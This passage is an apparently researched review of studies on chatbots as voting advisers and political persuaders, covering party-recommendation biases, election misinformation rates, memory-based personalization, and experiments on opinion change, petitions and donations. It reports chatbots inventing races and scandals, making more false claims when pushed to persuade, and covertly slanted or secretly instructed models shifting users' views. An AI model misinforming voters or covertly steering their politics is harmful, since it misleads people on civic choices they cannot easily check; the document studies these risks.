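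Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. The AfD gets a lot of media coverage, so it may appear more often in the training data. Or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would send voters who want tighter limits to the AfD, much as the one-point error sent the voter in the example to Party B. Gemini may also weigh the issues in its own way. Asking it to place every party on the three scales would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't do that.

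### The same few parties

Japan held an election for its Lower House on 8 February 2026, after a campaign so short that parties published their manifestos only days before the vote. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. Each profile gave a gender, a region, and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside. Nearly all also gave the voter's opinion on one policy, described as the most important to that voter. The models had to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

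The policy opinion mattered most, changing the chance of getting a particular party by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic traits. Left-leaning opinions made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. For example, the probability of a Communist recommendation was 37 to 98 points higher for a voter who opposed amending the constitution than for one who gave no opinion. The models didn't favor the left in general, since when the profile contained no opinion, three of them recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41 to 50 percent of the time and four of the five almost never chose the Communists.

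At least one other party, usually the small Social Democratic Party, shared each of the Communists' left-leaning positions. Given only one issue, the congruence formula would therefore have produced a tie, which a voting advice application could have shown. The models had to name a single party, and they kept breaking the tie the same way.

Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, is open to everyone. The newspaper looks like an ordinary news site, and models often labeled it as news media. Major Japanese newspapers use technical barriers against AI companies. In 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites were the largest category of source, and most of those links went to the Communist Party.

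Some of their own results count against this explanation. The version of xAI's Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers and cited Nikkei's site most, yet it still had one of the strongest tendencies to recommend the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall also repeated the test in March with web search turned off. The effect became much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, but not in the other two models they retested. In a newer model, GPT-5.4, left-leaning opinions raised the probability of a Communist recommendation by 56 points with search and 60 without it. Live search therefore can't be the main cause in every model. The party's open website may also have supplied a lot of training data, which would fit these results, but nobody has tested that.

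Refusals also varied by model and by the voter's opinion. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 55 percent of the profiles without an opinion, 21 percent of those with a right-leaning opinion and 16 percent of those with a left-leaning one. Among profiles with an opinion, it refused especially often when the voter favored limits on foreign workers, at 38 percent. Both versions of Grok always named a party.

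Danish researchers also found that chatbots' recommendations were concentrated on a few parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election questionnaire, then asked models from several companies to recommend a party for each voter, without giving the models any background information. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

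The same models' own answers to political questions were centrist or left of center. That can't fully explain their recommendations, because Liberal Alliance is on the right. As in Germany, the models seem to have favored particular parties in different parts of the political spectrum.

### A winning party that ChatGPT missed

The German and Japanese studies had to define a good recommendation. In Hungary, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) mostly avoided this problem by giving each voter profile exactly the same positions as one party. The congruence formula would give that party a perfect score of 0.

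For Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave voter profiles for five parties to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026. They asked either whom to vote for or what percentage of the voter's views each party shared, and repeated every combination ten times, for 200 answers in total.

Gemini identified the profile of the governing party, Fidesz, in all ten of its answers about whom to vote for, and ChatGPT did so in five. Gemini identified Tisza, the main opposition party, only once in ten tries, and ChatGPT never made it the main recommendation. In half of its answers, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. That party had no significant chance of reaching the 5 percent of votes needed to enter parliament, so a Tisza supporter who followed the suggestion would probably have wasted their vote.

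Tisza won the election in April with a two-thirds majority. Liberties doesn't claim that chatbots affected the result. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, which covers the full study, puts ChatGPT's failure rate on Tisza profiles at 90 percent instead of 100. With ten repetitions, the difference could be one answer. In 96 percent of all responses, the chatbots mentioned parties that weren't on the national ballot.

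The answers also varied far more than Gemini's did in Germany. For the same Fidesz-aligned profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Hungarian Socialist Party at 25–35 percent in one run and 60–70 percent in another. Many answers began with a disclaimer that the chatbot couldn't tell people how to vote or calculate an exact match, then ranked the parties anyway. Simon, in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, suspects that these disclaimers make the advice seem more trustworthy. That is plausible, but the study didn't show the answers to voters.

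The full report suggests that Tisza rose too quickly after 2024 for models that rely on older information. Other new parties did badly too. Gemini hardly ever recommended Germany's BSW, founded in 2024, and the models in Japan rarely chose Team Mirai, founded in 2025. But Denmark's Moderates are also fairly new, and chatbots recommended them too often, so a party's age is at best part of the explanation.

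### Who is on the ballot

American voters often choose between individual candidates, so a chatbot needs accurate information about who is running before it can compare them. In autumn 2025, the nonprofit States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries basic questions about voting, and found errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that a second round in early 2026 found no errors in 402 answers. The second round asked different questions and covered fewer states, and many of Google's answers had become lists of links, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

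Even accurate answers could leave out candidates. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT's list was incomplete 89 percent of the time. Arizona accounted for much of this, because candidates there were still entering the race. An incomplete list is a serious flaw in a recommendation, because the voter's best match may be missing from it.

Other checks in 2026 found plenty of errors:

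- Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections had at least one factual error.
- In Scotland, the research organization Demos asked about three real constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions, according to Anchor Change. The AI services invented scandals and falsely told voters that they needed identification at polling stations.
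- In October, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on how to vote. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story gives 13.9 percent of answers as outdated or wrong, and 5.9 percent as wrong in a way that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

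In the largest test, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude presented local politicians in Wyoming as federal candidates. The chatbots left out the congressional district for the address 48 percent of the time. Many mistakes came from websites that appeared to have been written with AI.

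Error rates probably ranged from zero to more than a third largely because some questions were harder than others. Many web pages give the date of a state's primary, but finding every race for a particular address means combining maps with current candidate lists. Some voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for down-ballot races, but those are the races where a chatbot is most likely to lack good information.

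### When the answer depends on the user

All the tests of recommendations so far used invented profiles or survey data, without the history that a regular user has with a chatbot. Such information could affect the answers. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found that the answers changed when the prompt included demographic details about the user.

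*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a test that a Princeton team ran just before the 2026 midterms. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers from −3 (favoring the Democrats) to +3 (favoring the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

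ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so its answers with and without memory would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers measured the average gap between the two settings and subtracted the gap between two answers from the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

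This effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. The effect came more from what the answers emphasized than from open endorsements, which appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one published example, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy when memory was off, but recommended the Democratic candidate when it was on. A single pair like this can't show that memory made the difference, because ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance.

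The experiment may understate how much answers differ in ordinary use. It used standard questions written by researchers, whereas Adam Johnson spent hours telling ChatGPT what he thought about immigration and the Republican Party before the conversation turned to the candidates. Users would want some of this variation, since a voter who cares about drug prices should get an answer about drug prices. Voting advice applications also personalize their results, but they use only the answers a voter has just given, while ChatGPT may draw on months of conversations without showing the user which parts affected the reply.

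Sarah Cen told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape it through further questions. MIT has since begun a larger project on what AI systems tell voters. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who is one of the project's leaders, said in Hsu's article that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### Who could gain from a flawed adviser

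The best argument for chatbots comes from the German study. Atkinson and Saproza estimate that the gain in congruence from following Gemini was 43 percent larger for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Voters who follow politics have less to gain because they already tend to support a party close to their views.

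Whether a chatbot helps therefore depends on what it replaces. Gemini's advice would probably be better than guessing, at least on the three issues in the study, but it looks worse than a voting advice application. Gemini recommended a less congruent party than the formula did to 32 percent of voters, and it could never do better by this measure because the formula always picks the party with the highest score.

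The voters with the most to gain from a chatbot's advice are also poorly placed to notice a mistake in it. A voter who knows German politics might wonder why Gemini recommended the AfD over the CDU/CSU, but one who doesn't would see only a party name and perhaps some sensible reasons. Many people also look for voting advice in the last days before an election (University of Amsterdam, 2025), when they have little time to check it.

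Experts have trouble finding the errors too. Atkinson and Saproza needed thousands of recommendations to find that Gemini favored the AfD, and they still couldn't say why. With a voting advice application, they could have looked up the party's position and redone the arithmetic.

These studies test the advice, not whether people follow it. The German voters never saw Gemini's recommendations, and the profiles in Japan, Hungary and Denmark didn't belong to real voters. The gain for uninformed voters and the AfD's extra share both assume that the voters all follow Gemini's advice.

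## How a conversation changes political opinions

Experiments show that talking with a chatbot can change a voter's political opinions, at least for a while. In most of them, researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, so the results show what a chatbot can do when it is told to persuade. Studying ordinary use, where the chatbot has no such instruction, requires different experiments.

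### One experiment, step by step

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with adults in Britain and collected 76,977 responses. Each participant answered three questions about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The experiments covered 707 issues, including public sector pay and mortgage rates (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025). Participants then chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards, they answered the three questions again.

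A control group also gave its opinion twice, but without a persuasive conversation in between. People sometimes change their answers just because they have thought about the issue, and the control group shows how much of this to expect. In later experiments, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic, which also rules out the possibility that merely talking to a chatbot changes people's answers.

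The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. A conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of three or four points. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

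### Smaller effects on familiar candidates

Opinions about presidential candidates were harder to change. In experiments published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue politely for one candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told News Central TV (*AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*) that about one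 in 25 Americans and one in 10 Canadians and Poles said their voting intention had changed. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, but few had heard much about the ballot measure. Chatbots probably have more influence where people know less, so the 3.9 points may be a poor guide to their influence on the local contests and ballot measures that people ask them about. The article also notes that the participants who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. Atkinson and Saproza had found that the least interested voters stood to gain most from following Gemini, so the voters who would benefit most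 from good advice may also be the easiest to mislead.

The American effect was about four times larger than the effects of campaign ads tested in 2016 and 2020, but those results come from separate experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with video directly, by randomly assigning Americans to talk to a chatbot or watch an advocacy video. Both argued for in-state college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. The video raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation took seven exchanges, so the chatbots' larger effect may be partly due to people spending more time with them.

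Chen and colleagues also compared models. In their second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's view on tuition or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people who agreed with it by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok roughly last in the earlier experiment, which used older versions of most of the models. Because the models were instructed to persuade, this ranking doesn't show that Claude users are more likely than Grok users to change their opinions after an ordinary chat.

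### Against debaters and canvassers

People try to persuade each other all the time, so a chatbot adds most to the risk if it is more persuasive than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched participants with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, had also chosen the ten British policy issues they thought they could argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

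| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. They converted 48 percent of the people who started out opposed, while the different groups of humans converted 24 to 34 percent. For the coaching, debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

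Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation months before an election would matter little by polling day. This may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot every week, because it is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

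### Many claims, delivered quickly

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models roughly match the debaters on both. These models' estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

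Slowing the AI down cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings of their partners fit this pattern. When the AI had to be brief, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell by about 12 points each, while its score for making people feel understood fell by 7.

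The 2025 experiments had already suggested that information matters most. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions, and the most successful told them to supply lots of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, are well regarded among campaigners, but both did worse than that basic instruction. Lin and colleagues forbade the chatbot to use facts, which made it far less persuasive.

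Chen and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. They used the same instruction to supply information, and overall it made no difference. It increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect somewhat but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship to how much people changed their minds. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest positive relationship.

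The result for calls to action could easily arise because a chatbot suggests calling a representative when the user already seems convinced. Chen and colleagues warn that these relationships may not be causal. A rating for sources and numbers also isn't a count of claims. GPT-5's drop is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But Chen and colleagues suspect that forbidding a model to use facts also makes it worse at conversation in general. Slowing the AI down has a similar problem, since a short, late reply differs from a long, instant one in more than its number of claims.

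Information remains the best-supported explanation, because the number of claims also predicts which humans are persuasive, and predicts it better than the number of words. But telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. It is also unclear why more claims work better. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take many arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them.

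### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower when models were pushed hardest to persuade. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information, and 78 percent otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. With these combinations, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16 percent across all combinations.

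Rand's explanation is that a chatbot pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A test by Hackenburg and colleagues supports him. They told a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to make information up. It made more false claims than when it was told just to supply information, but was no more persuasive.

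In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as strongly associated with opinion change as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A conservative voter who asks a chatbot to argue for their own side may therefore get a less reliable account than a liberal voter who does the same.

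### Knowing the user adds little

Many people worry that AI will find the argument most likely to persuade each individual. Campaigners call this microtargeting, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars think it works, though some disagree. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing arguments. They gave the model the participant's opening opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included details such as age, ideology and party, and used a second model with access to those details to choose the replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods added more than one point.

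Other changes had much larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial phase. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. When this model selected its replies, a small version of Llama rose from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company.

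The personalization result is limited evidence about AI companions. Even the chatbots without a profile could read what people typed and respond to it, so the 0.43 points measure only the profile's added effect. The profile held only a few demographic facts and a short explanation of one opinion, while someone who confides in a chatbot may have told it about their marriage, their debts and the people they admire. None of the experiments gave a model that kind of history.

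### When nobody asks to be persuaded

Users can't guard against a chatbot's slant if they don't know about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants knew only that they would be using AI. In one task, they used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81 percent of opening questions asked what the subject was. Democrats who got the conservative model still became more favorable to the conservative position than Democrats who got the neutral one.

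In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found, with 336 participants, that a chatbot could change people's choices about American defense spending just by framing the issue around particular values.

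About half of the people who used a slanted model in Fisher and colleagues' study recognized that it was biased, but the model seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. The study was small, though, and could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

A chatbot can influence opinions even if nobody has given it a slant. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events changed readers' social and political opinions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) reports that this happened even when the summaries were accurate. The choice of which facts to include may be enough to change opinions, as with the true facts that Downs wrote about in 1957.

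People's opinions also change when they look things up without a chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or an internet search. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell about as much in the chatbot group as in the search group, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. Both groups also moved toward progressive views by similar amounts. Without the search group, that shift could easily have looked like the effect of a left-leaning chatbot.

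In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no difference to participants' final beliefs. This seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. One possible reason is that the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out in the average. Luettgau and colleagues' results are reassuring about ordinary research on well-covered subjects, but they don't show that a chatbot with a consistent slant would be harmless.

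### Persuasion, with some trust in it

These experiments mostly measured persuasion, rather than deference to the chatbot. The slowed-down AI made its position just as clear as the fast one did, but it made fewer claims, and its effect was about four points smaller. If participants had simply adopted the chatbot's view because a chatbot held it, the number of claims shouldn't have mattered much, so at least that part of the fast AI's influence didn't come from its stated position alone.

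Respect for AI in particular doesn't seem to explain the results either. Participants in the 2026 experiments didn't know whether their partner was a human or a machine. In another study Waldron describes, by Rand and colleagues, an AI that argued against conspiracy theories weakened people's belief in them even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. But people defer to experts too, so the study doesn't show how much the supposed expertise helped.

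People's opinion of the source does matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which the chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. A careful listener might react the same way, since it makes sense to doubt a partisan's facts.

People probably defer to the AI on those facts. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes makes one roughly every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Participants could follow the argument and judge whether it supported the conclusion, but they had to take most of its factual premises on trust, and the false ones seem to have been about as persuasive as the true ones. This is a form of partial deference, in which the person reasons from facts the chatbot supplied.

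None of these studies measured how many people would adopt a political position if the chatbot named it without giving reasons. Fisher and colleagues' budget task came closest to a request for advice, since 48 percent of participants asked the model for its opinion, but the model could explain its suggestions. The participants also had no history with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI, though more persuasive than human strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts.

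## From changed opinions to votes, petitions and donations

Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions. Researchers have to measure actions separately, because a voter who comes to agree with a cause may still do nothing for it, and someone who has agreed for years may finally sign a petition because somebody asked.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant rated their support for a petition and the organization behind it, then chatted with an AI model for an average of seven minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant to sign and not to reveal this aim. A control group instead chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

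The petitions were real and covered causes including nuclear disarmament, proportional representation, facial recognition, pig welfare and asylum seekers' right to work. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. This is a much better test than asking people whether they would sign.

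| Effect of the conversation | September 2025 (8,000 responses) | March 2026 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Sent charity money to the petition's organization, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own study bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (8 pence) | Not measured |
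| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, up to 100 | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effect on clicks came partly from a single petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it. The effect on signatures was fairly consistent across causes. It also matched or exceeded the effects in many other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, although those studies vary widely. The larger effect in March doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive, because the researchers had also changed the instructions and two of the causes.

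The control participants had also rated the petition, but they hadn't just spent seven minutes discussing it. Neither experiment had a group that read a leaflet about the cause, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on having a conversation.

### Why the best arguments didn't bring the most signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the correlation would have been close to 1 if the same conversations had been best at both.

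With only fifteen and eight data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to explain. And because the correlations compare types of conversation rather than people, they don't rule out that participants whose opinions changed were more likely to sign.

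The results on information are more convincing. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were the most successful kind in the 2025 experiments on opinions. In the first petition experiment, they raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but the effect on signing was about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, information about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures.

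Even that smallest effect was 16.2 points, so facts didn't discourage people from acting, but they gave the chatbot no extra advantage. The other strategies drew on familiar ideas from psychology, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan. A model that could combine all of them did best, but only by a small margin.

Opinions changed mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Participants who already gave the petition the top score couldn't raise it further, which could have explained part of this pattern, but the researchers' check suggested that it didn't. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

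Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found a difference between belief and behavior. They had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the chatbots that had argued against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while those that had argued for it had little. People may be unwilling to repeat in public a dubious claim that they half believe.

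### Against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK for the last of the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. The firm had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Some of the 2,888 participants had a text chat with a canvasser and others with Claude Opus 4.6, while the control group chatted about something nonpolitical. Each participant got a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity after the chat.

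Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. Claude clearly had the larger effect, but how many times larger is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and they might do better in person.

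The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Information may therefore prompt people to act when it concerns the action itself rather than the wider issue, though the researchers didn't test Claude with any other approach in this experiment. In the first petition experiment, conversations raised donations by only 4.9 percent of the bonus, but they were mainly aimed at getting signatures.

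When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the original donations were fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence of how people ordinarily give. The objection seems right, because handing over part of an unexpected bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment, and voting can take an hour and a trip across town.

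### Prompting people who already agree

If these results hold outside experiments, a trusted chatbot may help activism more by prompting sympathizers to act than by converting opponents. A user who has complained to a chatbot for months about a polluted river already agrees with the campaign to clean it up. The chatbot would only have to mention the campaign's petition and help the user fill in the form.

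Nobody has tested this inference. The participants had no history with the chatbot, and an ordinary assistant has no instruction to collect signatures. The 2024 British survey offers some indirect support, since users who reported an effect on their voting intentions mostly said they had been encouraged to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, and cite a study of friends who texted one another about voting in the 2018 American midterms. Whether a chatbot can have the same effect as a friend is a separate question.

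When someone who was going to vote anyway switches sides, the election margin changes by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. Mobilizing a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes the margin by only one. Mobilization would therefore affect the margin more only if chatbots could mobilize more than twice as many people as they convert.

### Little sign of it in real campaigns

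Researchers paid participants in the petition and donation experiments to have a conversation, but a campaign has to find people willing to have one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting anyone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

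Several campaigns tried using AI to converse with voters before the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), in most such campaigns a human writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

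*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that got a response from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. If that campaign had texted 100,000 people, it would have had 170 to 340 long conversations. In the 2024 election experiment, about one in 25 Americans said that a chatbot had changed their voting intention. At that rate, the long conversations would have changed 7 to 14 votes.

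A partner at Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, told NPR that its response rate was higher, at 5 to 10 percent. He also said the company had sent two and a half million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred messages. The two figures may be compatible, since one person can receive several texts, but both come from someone with a commercial interest in them.

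Tadepalli looks for larger effects and doesn't find them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and did badly. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas effective late advertising should have helped Republicans beat their polls. The foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on them also reached almost no real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

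The election results are weaker evidence than they look. Republicans could have lost for many other reasons, and might have lost by more without the ads. An effect of half a point would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points. Most importantly, the campaigns used AI to make ads, whereas the experiments found large effects from conversations. The low response to chatbot texts is much better evidence, because the texts offered the same kind of exchange that worked so well when researchers paid people to take part.

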